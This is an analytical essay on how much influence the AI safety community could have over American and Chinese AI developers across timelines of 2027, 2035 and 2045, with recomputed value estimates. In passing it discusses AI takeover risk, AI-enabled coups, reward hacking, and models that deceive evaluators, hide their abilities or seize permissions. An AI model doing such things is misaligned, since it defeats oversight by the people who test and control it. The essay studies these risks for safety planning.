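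Political control could help or hurt safety work. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" in September 2026. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Officials who hold these views would be reluctant to delay a project for safety. But Americans will elect a president five times before the end of 2045, and a single appointment could open a project to safety advice or close it off.

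The 0.4 is an average over very different projects. An early project would bring in many safety-minded staff from today's companies, so influence might be 0.6. By 2045, officials could have trained the project's staff themselves, and influence might then be only 0.2. With those figures, the average is 0.94 for 2027 and 0.36 for 2045.

Access to a government project would be poorer, but a government could do what no company can and impose the same precautions on every American company. None of them would then lose its place to a domestic rival by being careful.

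This matters most for precautions that demand a lot from the developer. Suppose the safety community wants a pause of several months just before takeoff. On the same scale, its influence over an American company might be only 0.1, because the company would be giving up its lead. Its influence might also be 0.1 over a Chinese developer, and 0.3 over a government project, which would still worry about China. The average is then 0.11 in 2027 and 0.16 in both 2035 and 2045. So short timelines may offer the most influence over techniques that demand little from the developer and the least over those that demand a lot.

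### Who works on AI safety in China

The best counts of Chinese safety research come from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier model safety over the previous six months, with 11 research groups writing a substantial share. By April 2026 the monthly count had reached 57, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is almost four times as many in about two years, though one month's total is noisy, and papers reduce risk only if developers use their results.

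Far fewer people can make a living from AI safety work in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes AI safety as a well-paid career in San Francisco, Washington or London but more of a hobby in China, where paid posts are scarce outside underfunded doctoral programmes. China has 539 billionaires, so it has the private wealth to fund more posts. But companies supply 77% of donations, most of the money goes to established causes such as health and education, and a 2016 law puts charity under the leadership of the Communist Party.

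Most AI safety work in China happens in state or state-backed institutions that have other main jobs. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to an exception. It has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database, but it also trains its own models. Its head, Zhou Bowen, chairs the working group on AI safety standards at TC260, a national standards committee. ChinaTalk calls this group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. A researcher whom Zhou trusts may therefore have more influence than someone who has written dozens of papers.

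China's official counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its well-connected members include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and Xue Lan, an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. But the association started without its own budget or staff, and it did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself.

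### What the companies promise and publish

Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments that AI developers made in Seoul in 2024. According to Lee, other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge, and DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2026), reported further steps in 2026: Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, and ByteDance had a new safety department.

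Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported that SemiAnalysis found safety results for only 31, and that only nine had results by launch day. The companies may have run tests in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. Still, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

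If Chinese developers take fewer precautions by default, influence over them may remove more risk. Suppose each unit of influence removed 50% more risk at a Chinese developer than at an American company. The 0.2 would then count as 0.3, and the 2045 average would rise from 0.42 to 0.47. This gain depends on the danger not already being so great that one more precaution makes little difference.

Worried American employees could reach Congress through the press, but the press is a much weaker channel in China. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, companies there must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and many have no whistleblower policy. American law doesn't generally require public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents anyway. Z.ai took down its public list of the software flaws GLM-5.3 had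 found and now plans to publish such findings through state databases.

Research is a better channel. In June, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably. The team concluded that reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, is an inevitable result of training a system hard towards an imperfect goal. Western alignment researchers worry about the same thing. Chinese companies also release the weights of many of their best models, so outsiders can study them and publish their findings without permission. A company that follows its rivals closely has good reason to copy a technique that makes its product more reliable, but much less reason to copy one that only makes it slower.

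### What officials mean by safety

A Chinese company also answers to officials, whose idea of safety differs from that of Western researchers. Lee describes the American debate as between safety and speed, and the Chinese debate as between control and speed. In a September 2026 essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could trigger unrest. Chen wanted stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, and more domestic technology, but did not call for slower development.

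The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so two sides can easily agree on a sentence but mean different things by it. When Xi Jinping says that AI must stay under human control, Lee asks whose control he means. The industrial ministries want use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some Chinese officials and researchers worry about frontier risks, but Lee thinks they have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

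Official attention to loss of control has nevertheless grown. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, a judgement that should change if advanced AI begins to look close. The government's latest safety framework, released in September 2026, lists models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide their abilities. But according to SemiAnalysis, it imposes no duties that grow with a model's capability.

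Adding such duties might be easier in China than in the United States. Chinese regulators already require companies to file details of their algorithms and undergo security assessments, so they could add a test for dangerous abilities to an existing process. They also move fast on dangers they recognise. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about flaws in an AI agent called OpenClaw in March 2026, and within about a week the Ministry of State Security had published a manual on using it safely. A Chinese official who took the risk of AI takeover as seriously could probably do more about it than anyone inside an American company.

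### Western groups and Chinese researchers

Western safety groups probably couldn't get a Chinese developer to do much by asking directly. Chinese researchers who share their aims could do more, and most of the 0.2 has to come from those researchers.

Much of the difficulty is distrust. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering. That month, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in a viral post that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Comments on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Yet Liu is worried about where AI is heading, and gives the same reason as American employees for continuing to build it, which is that other companies would do so anyway.

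Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, similarly argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A Western group that asks China to slow down therefore faces more resistance than one that offers a better way to test models.

How much of the 0.2 a planner can count depends on their role. A Western researcher with a new monitoring technique can count all of it, because the technique works just as well if a colleague at Tsinghua University persuades DeepSeek to use it. A Western funder trying to raise the 0.2 can count only the difference their money makes. Chinese researchers may make much of the progress without foreign help, and foreign help could even make their work harder.

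Chinese law also limits what a foreign funder can do. Under a 2016 law on overseas nonprofits, foreign organisations must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of the public security authorities. Within a few years of the law, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it from domestic sources. ChinaTalk thinks that even a Chinese government fully convinced of AI's dangers would be unlikely to allow large-scale foreign funding of Chinese organisations. The billions that Anthropic's shareholders may soon give away will therefore do little to solve the Chinese safety community's shortage of money.

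Foreign researchers can still publish and meet their Chinese counterparts. At a Concordia AI forum in Shanghai in July 2026, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio discussed AI governance with Zhou and Xue. Kwan Yee Ng, who presented Concordia AI's reading of Chinese regulation in the talk *AI Policy in China*, is listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Before the Trump–Xi summit in May, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks cited the International AI Safety Report in an essay, where it warned about loss of control and said only China and the United States could lead an effective response. Foreign research can therefore reach people who advise the Chinese government, though these examples don't show that any developer changed its plans.

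Training Chinese students abroad is a less direct way to influence AI development in China than it looks, because most would probably stay and strengthen the field in the West, judging by Qian's figures on Chinese-born researchers.

### Whether time can close the gap

With the other numbers unchanged, each extra 0.1 of influence over a Chinese developer adds 0.05 to the average in 2045, 0.02 in 2035 and 0.005 in 2027. For the 2045 average to match the 0.66 of the 2035 case, influence in China would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.68. Influence in China cannot close the gap with short timelines on its own, because matching the 0.93 of the 2027 case would take 1.22. That is more than the safety community has over today's American companies, even though its members helped found one. If influence over a government project rose as well, both would have to reach about 0.91 to match the 2027 case.

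Influence in China can still be worth building. If the three dates were equally likely, an extra 0.1 of influence there would add 0.025 on average, compared with 0.022 for a US government project and 0.053 for American companies. Gains in China are therefore worth about half as much as equal gains at American companies. But if someone is in a position to make them, they could be the better investment, because so few people are pursuing them.

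The strongest reply to the pessimistic average is that 0.2 is a guess about a safety community that is still very new, and the long-timeline case leaves almost twenty years to build it. Taylor and MacAskill think a strong safety community in China is more valuable on longer timelines, partly for this reason.

Climate policy gives some idea of how long such a change takes. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) recounts that China was a founding member of the UN's climate panel in 1988 but spent years resisting binding commitments. Some Chinese commentators called climate policy a Western plot to hold the country back, much as state media now describe calls to slow AI. The turning point came after twelve government agencies spent four years studying the effects of climate change on China. Their 2006 report found that it already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. By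 2011, clean technology was a core part of the Five-Year Plan.

The report came after 18 years and the plan after 23. If AI safety follows the same course from 2023, when China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, it will reach those points in 2041 and 2046. Both dates are too late for the 2035 case, and only the first is in time for the 2045 case. One example is weak evidence about speed, and AI is developing much faster than the climate changes. But Chan also concludes from the climate example that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority and not as a foreign demand. Foreigners can supply evidence for that view but can't persuade policymakers of it themselves.

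A serious accident could speed up the process without giving outsiders more influence. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about releasing model weights openly. But she expects the government to respond as it did to COVID-19, by closing itself off instead of sharing what had happened. Chinese researchers might then gain influence over developers just as foreign researchers lost contact with them. Xi's speech on AI risks at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 is similarly ambiguous. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* was unsure whether it would lead to more technical safety research or to tighter control of the industry.

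Beijing could also undo years of work by closing a safety organisation it came to regard as an American front and punishing its Chinese partners. Personal contacts need constant renewal, since at the rate of decay Cook assumed, hardly any of today's influence would be left by 2045. Influence through published methods, technical standards and trained Chinese researchers should last longer, and it exposes fewer people to suspicion.

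### Agreements between governments

A treaty could constrain a developer even if nobody in the safety community knows anyone there. Western groups would not have to persuade DeepSeek or a secret American project, but somebody would have to persuade the Chinese and American governments.

The United States and China have a thin record of official talks on AI, which began in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Geneva talks made no meaningful progress because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted to lift export controls. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* is more positive, crediting the talks with an agreement later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal discussions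 of AI risk for two years. In late 2025 Xi told Trump that the countries had good prospects for cooperation on AI, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing the subject, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Talks on AI between the US and China sped up in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times. In May they agreed to start a dialogue on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). In November, according to Bessent, they agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created. None of the agreements limits what a company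 may train, and Trump had said before the September talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

If transformative AI arrives in 2027, the incident channel is the part most likely to matter. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on how to evaluate models and joint exercises for AI emergencies.

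Any broader rules would have to bind the United States and China equally. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not passively accept rules defined by the United States alone. China would therefore probably not agree to follow an American law, such as the waiting period Amodei proposes. Both countries would have to accept inspections of their own developers.

The most obvious trade is "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. But if timelines are short, the controls also help keep an American developer in the lead, so the deal would give up some of that advantage in return for promises that may be hard to check. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety without maximum pressure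 from export controls. That pressure could also provoke retaliation. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the November meeting, and analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Beijing was ready to answer further restrictions in kind. They also expected Trump to have less room to keep his promises now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress.

Suppose a treaty with working inspections raised influence over both a US government project and a Chinese developer to 0.5. The 2045 average would then be 0.60 instead of 0.42. If such a treaty has a 30% chance of existing by 2045, the expected gain is about 0.05, as much as raising influence over a Chinese developer from 0.2 to 0.31 without a treaty. In the 2027 case, even a treaty that was certain would add only 0.02. That figure excludes the treaty's main benefit on short timelines, which is that American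 companies could slow down without handing the lead to China, but there is almost no chance of negotiating one by 2027.

Governments cannot sign a treaty of this kind until inspectors have a way to check what the other side is training. Western researchers can develop and test such methods now, in American data centres, without an approved partner in China.

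## How much a Chinese-led outcome changes the value of success

Suppose the safety community gains influence in China, and in 2045 a Chinese company builds transformative AI without losing control of it. The future then depends on who controls that AI. If that future is much worse than the one an American company would have led to, preventing an AI takeover in China is less valuable, and planning for long timelines is worth less than the level of risk alone would suggest. In the leverage formulas, this would lower V, the value of the future without an AI takeover.

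In an appendix to their January note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each estimated V for the three reference cases. They assumed that almost all the value the future could have lies in outcomes close to the best achievable one, which they call near-best futures. V is then simply the chance of reaching one. A world that avoids an AI takeover still has to avoid four other failures over the next century or so:

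- extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources
- another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, that ends civilisation or leaves it less democratic and open-minded
- bad starting values, meaning that too few of the people with power hold values that careful thought would turn into the right ones
- failures of reflection or bargaining, in which people fix their values too early, suppress important ideas, or cannot make deals with people who want something different

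Each probability assumes that the world has avoided the failures listed before it, so V is the product of all four. A near-best future might not follow even if the world avoids all of these failures, but Taylor and MacAskill had no strong view on how the chance that it does varies with the date, so they set that chance to 1.

| Chance of avoiding the failure | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
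|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Bad starting values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failed reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |
| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

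The largest discrepancy is in Taylor's figure for 2045, where the four factors multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14. Taylor and MacAskill used the published figure to conclude that, for Taylor, success is worth 1.93 times as much in 2035 as in 2045. The correct ratio is about 1.75. Someone who works against takeover and accepts Taylor's factors should prefer 2035 unless they can remove 75% more risk in 2045, rather than 93% more. The order of the dates stays the same, with 2035 first, 2027 second and 2045 last.

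MacAskill's V is about a fifth of Taylor's for 2027, mostly because MacAskill sets a much higher standard for starting values. He gives some weight to the view that only people who already sympathise with utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much wellbeing they produce, would meet it. This difference hardly affects the comparison between dates, because each standard applies to all three, but it does affect the choice between kinds of work. On MacAskill's figure for 2027, with an 80% chance of no takeover, improving the future by one point does about 18 times as much good as cutting takeover risk by the same amount, compared with about four times on Taylor's. But one point is also a much bigger achievement when V is only 0.044, since it would raise the value of the future by nearly a quarter.

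### Rebuilding the power factor

Taylor and MacAskill explain their estimate for only one of the four factors, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power. Taylor starts with the chance that each country gains a decisive strategic advantage. If China does, Taylor puts the chance that fewer than 20 people end up in control at about 50%. If the United States does, the main danger is a coup, which Taylor thinks is less likely with longer timelines because takeoff would be slower and the world better prepared.

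| Taylor's estimates | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Extreme concentration by that route (× 50%) | 5.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| The US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Coup, if the US dominates | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Extreme concentration by that route | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance of avoiding both | 76.3% | 79.5% | 72.6% |

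The first two results match Taylor's published 76% and 80%, and the last is slightly below the published 75%. The same method nearly reproduces MacAskill's figures. MacAskill estimates a 50% chance that extreme concentration follows Chinese dominance and, depending on the year, a 10% to 20% chance that it follows American dominance. Using 20% for 2027 and 10% after that gives 80.7%, 86.5% and 82.0%. The published 80.1% for 2045 is probably an error, since 82% also gives the published product of 0.043.

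The table shows why 2035 comes out best. Between 2027 and 2035, the danger of an American coup falls by 13 percentage points, while the danger of Chinese dominance rises by 10. Over the next ten years, the danger of Chinese dominance rises by another 10 points, but the danger of an American coup has only three points left to fall. Delay therefore helps until 2035 and hurts after that.

This factor depends on the 50% chance that Chinese dominance leads to extreme concentration of power, and neither of them gives a calculation for it. If the chance were only 15%, Taylor's power factor would be about as good in 2045 as in 2035. Below 41%, it would be better in 2045 than in 2027. Above 66%, it would be worse in 2035 than in 2027, and short timelines would look best. Both also assume that power never becomes this concentrated if no country dominates. This favours long timelines, because they think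 dominance by any country becomes less likely over time.

### How much of the drop after 2035 comes from China

According to Taylor and MacAskill, the growing influence of authoritarian governments such as China is the main reason the future is worth less on long timelines than on medium ones. Their factors only partly support that claim. Dividing each factor's 2035 value by its 2045 value shows how much that factor contributes to the drop.

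| How many times higher in 2035 than in 2045 | Taylor | MacAskill (82% for power in 2045) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Other catastrophe | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Starting values | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| Reflection and bargaining | 1.38 | 1.04 |
| All four multiplied | 1.75 | 1.58 |

Taylor and MacAskill agree that 2035 is better than 2045 but disagree about why. Taylor's main reason is that people would reason and bargain less well in 2045, which MacAskill thinks would hardly change. MacAskill gives the most weight to the people in power having worse values, which matters about half as much to Taylor. The power factor, which explicitly includes the effect of China, contributes little to either total. Their agreement would be stronger support for the ranking if they also agreed on the reasons.

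China does appear in their reasons for the other factors. For starting values, both argue that power can be dangerously concentrated even when more than 20 people share it. Taylor thinks such concentration is somewhat more likely if timelines are very long, because Chinese dominance is more likely then. MacAskill also thinks Chinese dominance makes it much more likely. But MacAskill's estimate also reflects a guess that sympathisers with utilitarianism are most likely to be in charge in 2035, and the note doesn't say how much of that is due to China.

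Taylor's reasons for the drop in reflection have less to do with China. An open society seems most likely on medium timelines, which probably reflects China's growing influence. But Taylor is also more worried about AI changing people's values against their will if AI arrives late. There is also a selection effect, because a world that gets through a very fast takeoff without a coup or a catastrophe has shown unusual competence, so Taylor expects it to handle later problems well too. Surviving a slow takeoff is easier, so it is weaker evidence of competence.

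Changing Taylor's assumptions one at a time tests the role of China. The table starts from the rebuilt power factor, which gives a V of 0.273 in 2035 and 0.152 in 2045.

| Change to Taylor's estimate | V in 2035 | V in 2045 | 2035 ÷ 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.152 | 1.80 |
| China's chance of dominance is 10% in 2045, and the US gets the rest | 0.273 | 0.188 | 1.45 |
| China's chance is 10% in both years | 0.300 | 0.188 | 1.60 |
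| Values and reflection in 2045 are as good as in 2035 | 0.273 | 0.246 | 1.11 |
| Values and reflection match, and China's chance is 10% in 2045 | 0.273 | 0.305 | 0.90 |
| Values and reflection match, and China's chance is 10% in both years | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.99 |

If China's chance of leading stays at 10% in 2045, the power factor for that year is about 0.90 instead of 0.73, but 2035 still comes out ahead by a ratio of 1.45. The order reverses only if the values and reflection factors also stay at their 2035 levels. How much China matters therefore depends on how much of the decline in those two factors we attribute to it.

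Chinese dominance alone probably cannot explain the whole drop. If a future dominated by China were worth nothing, and every other future were worth the same in 2035 as in 2045, the drop would depend only on the chance of avoiding Chinese dominance. On Taylor's figures, that chance falls from 70% to 50%, so 2035 would be 1.4 times as valuable as 2045. On MacAskill's, it falls from 85% to 70%, a ratio of 1.2. Both ratios are smaller than the totals of 1.75 and 1.58, even though zero is the lowest value the scale allows for a future dominated by China. The rest has to come from Chinese influence that stops short of dominance or from something that would make 2045 worse no matter who led.

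### Why a Chinese-led future might be worse

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which limits how much they can repress. AI could do that work instead. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities on a scale human officers could not have achieved alone. A ruler who no longer needs soldiers or police to obey has much less to fear from them, so the regime could last indefinitely.

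Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the tighter export controls that the paper recommends, so it is not a neutral judge. But the mechanism does not depend on Anthropic's motives, and it is also why a 50% chance of extreme concentration under Chinese dominance isn't obviously too high. Power in China is already in the hands of one party and, to a large extent, one leader. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who considers China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

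Americans also have more ways to stop a leader who tries to use AI to seize power. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked LessWrong readers to defend the usual preference for an American lead over one by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Erich Grunewald replied that voters, courts, a free press and independent nonprofits are much weaker checks in China. Grunewald also thought outsiders would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project, citing the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19.

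The other main argument concerns how people would decide what to do with the future. The essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* takes a broadly utilitarian view and is surprisingly optimistic about ordinary life under Chinese rule. It suggests that the average person's welfare would be fairly high, since superintelligence could plan an economy without blunders like those of the Great Leap Forward. A government that nobody could overthrow might also tolerate more dissent, though authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed control once secure.

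The essay raises the concern that this future would stop improving. Over recent centuries people have extended moral concern to peasants, women, minorities and animals, and the essay attributes most of that progress to the West. If the best futures depend on moral ideas nobody has had yet, a society that punishes unorthodox ideas is less likely to find them. A future that is pretty good for everyone could then fall far short of the best one, and the loss would affect all future people.

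The essay blames the Party's system of government, not Chinese culture. Taiwan shares that cultural heritage but does much better on openness and political innovation. The distinction matters when planning for 2045 because a country's institutions can change in twenty years. In their estimates, Taylor and MacAskill presumably allow for some chance that China will be freer by then, but they do not say how large.

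A survey that researchers described in the comments on the essay points the same way. They ran it in several countries and kept more than 1,000 participants after removing careless ones. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently agreed with statements such as one saying they would create a system to make deserving people suffer unbearable pain forever, compared with 10–14% of Americans. If that difference were real and persisted, it would bear directly on starting values. But the samples came from the internet, the questions were strange, and a commenter noted that more Chinese than Western participants seemed to answer carelessly. The survey also measured the public's views, while the calculation depends on the views of whoever holds power.

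### Why the difference might be small

Taylor's estimates imply that the United States is the greater danger on short timelines. An American coup accounts for 18.7 percentage points of the risk of extreme concentration in 2027, and Chinese dominance accounts for 5. This is partly because the United States is much more likely to lead. But Taylor also puts the risk of a coup on short timelines at 22% if the United States dominates, nearly half the 50% risk under Chinese dominance.

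The post *AI-enabled coups*, which introduces a longer report, describes such coups as closely parallel to an AI takeover, except that a small group of people seizes power instead of the AI. It considers the two dangers comparable in importance, although far fewer people work on coups. The best way to take over the world might be to stage a coup in whichever country leads in superhuman AI, then use that country to dominate the rest. If timelines are short, that country would almost certainly be the United States. In a fast takeoff, Congress and the courts would have only weeks or months to notice.

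A commenter in the discussion that Tomás B. started went further and argued that no democracy could survive superintelligence. The commenter reasoned that whichever group controlled it would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, at home and abroad, and that elections and courts could not restrain that group. This argument is too strong, because a government could divide control of the technology among several institutions. But it shows that we should compare the people who would control AI in each country, rather than compare China with an idealised democracy.

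Amodei accepts part of this point. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main demand in the essay Axios quotes is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like autocracies. If the United States did not do this, an American lead would be worth less than its current institutions suggest.

Another objection is that a dominant China might leave other countries alone. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in reply to Amodei that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries, and that what matters to outsiders is whether it is aggressive. This bears on the 50% because Taylor and MacAskill's definition of extreme concentration requires a handful of people to control nearly all the world's resources. A dictatorship that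 dominated its rivals but left them alone would not meet it. However, a state with a decisive advantage would have little to lose by using it, and it could develop new ambitions at any time in the following century.

*China won't win the AI race*, a 2026 LessWrong post, concludes that a Chinese win would not be much worse than an American one. It says the American government already uses AI to assist illegal wars and has punished a company that raised safety concerns. It also doubts that Americans would share the wealth AI created, since they share their present wealth so unequally, and warns that America might become an oligarchy. The post still mildly prefers an American win. A commenter replied that it confuses one administration with the American state, whose leaders voters can replace. That reply has little force if timelines are short, since no presidential election falls before the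 end of 2027.

MacAskill, crediting Taylor, sees a consideration about reflection that favours China. AI systems could become so persuasive that ideas spread because they are catchy rather than true. People might adopt values that they would have rejected on careful thought, and never recover. A state that controls information could protect its citizens from this, as long as it had not already fixed on false ideas. MacAskill expects that an open society is more likely overall to let the best ideas win, but he is particularly unconfident about the reflection factor, which is Taylor's main reason for rating 2045 so low.

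It is also uncertain whether Chinese or Western values would lead to a worse future. In the comments on the essay about a CCP-dominated future, one reader pointed out that belief in eternal punishment after death is far more common in the West. The essay's utilitarian outlook would count that belief among the worst ideas to build into the future. The reader slightly preferred a Chinese-led future, despite their family's history with the Party, but thought both possibilities incredibly risky. The survey of attitudes to eternal punishment was posted in reply to this comment. We can't infer from the comment or the survey what a few leaders would want after years of advice from a superintelligence.

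#### Arguments that belong to takeover risk

Some arguments about a Chinese lead concern the chance of an AI takeover, so they bear on Q rather than V. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* expects a Chinese lead to make takeover more likely, because fewer people in China understand the risk and because any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, so both countries would race and have little time for safety work. *China won't win the AI race* takes the opposite view. It argues that the Party is obsessed with keeping power and would see a superintelligence as a rival, so it would be quicker than Washington to stop a dangerous project. This requires officials to recognise the danger and tell their superiors. The post itself compares the problem to Chernobyl, where nobody wanted to report bad news.

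If takeover were more likely under a Chinese builder, work to prevent it would have more leverage there. Suppose the risk is 10% under an American builder and 20% under a Chinese one. The slope of the S-shaped curve is 0.09 at 10% and 0.16 at 20%, so the same effort removes about 1.8 times as much risk under the Chinese builder. It would therefore do more good there unless a Chinese-led future was worth less than 56% as much as an American-led one. By Taylor's power factor alone, a Chinese-led future is worth 54% as much for 2045 (50% against 93%), so the two effects nearly cancel. The safety community has less influence over a Chinese developer, so the effort would then do more good under the American one.

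That result applies to work against takeover. For work on the trajectory of the future, a bleak view of Chinese rule is a reason to pay more attention to China. In 2045, lowering the chance of extreme concentration of power under Chinese dominance by one percentage point would add 0.5 points to Taylor's power factor, compared with 0.35 for lowering the American coup risk by the same amount. In 2027, the gains would be 0.1 and 0.85 points respectively. But people outside China would probably find it much harder to lower the risk there, and a Western organisation that tried to limit the Party's power would quickly lose its contacts in Beijing.

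### How easily the ranking could change

Taylor and MacAskill initially expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines, because short ones looked so chaotic. They ended up ranking medium timelines highest, partly because they had underestimated how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes with time. They say they could easily have ranked short timelines first with a slightly different model, or with the same model on a different day.

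If Taylor raised the values and reflection factors for 2027 by only eight percentage points each, to 65% and 58%, the 2027 case would overtake 2035. Taylor describes the numbers for both factors as "illegible guesses", meaning that no explicit reasoning connects them to the arguments. These two factors account for about 85% of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 in both Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates. If they were the same on every timeline, 2035 would be worth only 4–6% more than 2027 and 7–8% more than 2045.

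Assuming that only near-best futures matter also enlarges the differences between years. Suppose instead that a future that avoids a takeover but falls short of near-best is worth half as much as a near-best one. Taylor's V would then be 0.61 in 2027, 0.64 in 2035 and 0.58 in 2045, so 2035 would be only 5% better than 2027 and 10% better than 2045. With MacAskill's figures, both gaps would shrink to less than 3%. If such a future is worth a tenth as much as a near-best one, the gaps are between 16% and 44%.

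Whether this matters depends on a person's ethics. Someone who thinks that a comfortable life for billions of people under an unadventurous dictatorship is a large part of what is worth saving should use a scale like the first one. On that scale the date makes little difference to the value of success, so they should choose between timelines by how much risk they can remove. Someone who shares the near-best view has more reason to favour 2035, but has to trust the two guesses. The scale also leaves out futures worse than an AI takeover, such as one whose rulers want to inflict suffering. Any real chance of such futures would lower V most for the timeline where they are most likely.

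The 30–50% advantage of medium timelines is therefore a mild reason to prefer them, and a confident view about crowding or influence could override it.

### The risk of waiting

A late arrival of transformative AI also leaves more years in which something else could go wrong. Early AI might help people engineer pandemics before anyone has superintelligent help preventing them. Rival powers may be most tempted to fight before one of them gains a decisive advantage. That temptation would disappear if one country won or if advanced AI helped several agree on a stable division of power.

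Taylor and MacAskill include this risk in the catastrophe factor, which changes little. Taylor's falls by one percentage point between 2027 and 2035 and by another by 2045, while MacAskill's falls by 1.5 points over each period. From 2027 to 2035, these declines imply an added risk of about 0.13% a year for Taylor and 0.19% for MacAskill. Both are somewhat higher than the 0.08% a year implied by the figures McAleese took from Ord for engineered pandemics and other new technologies.

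MacAskill expects a longer perilous period to be more dangerous. Taylor sees considerations on both sides, expecting that by 2045 governments will have better defences against bioweapons but more people will have the means to make them. Taylor also thinks war could be less likely if takeoff is either very fast or very slow. In a very fast takeoff, one side might win before the other realised it had a reason to fight, and a very slow one would leave time for treaties. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* finds the effect of a lead's size equally unclear, since a country far behind may give up or become desperate.

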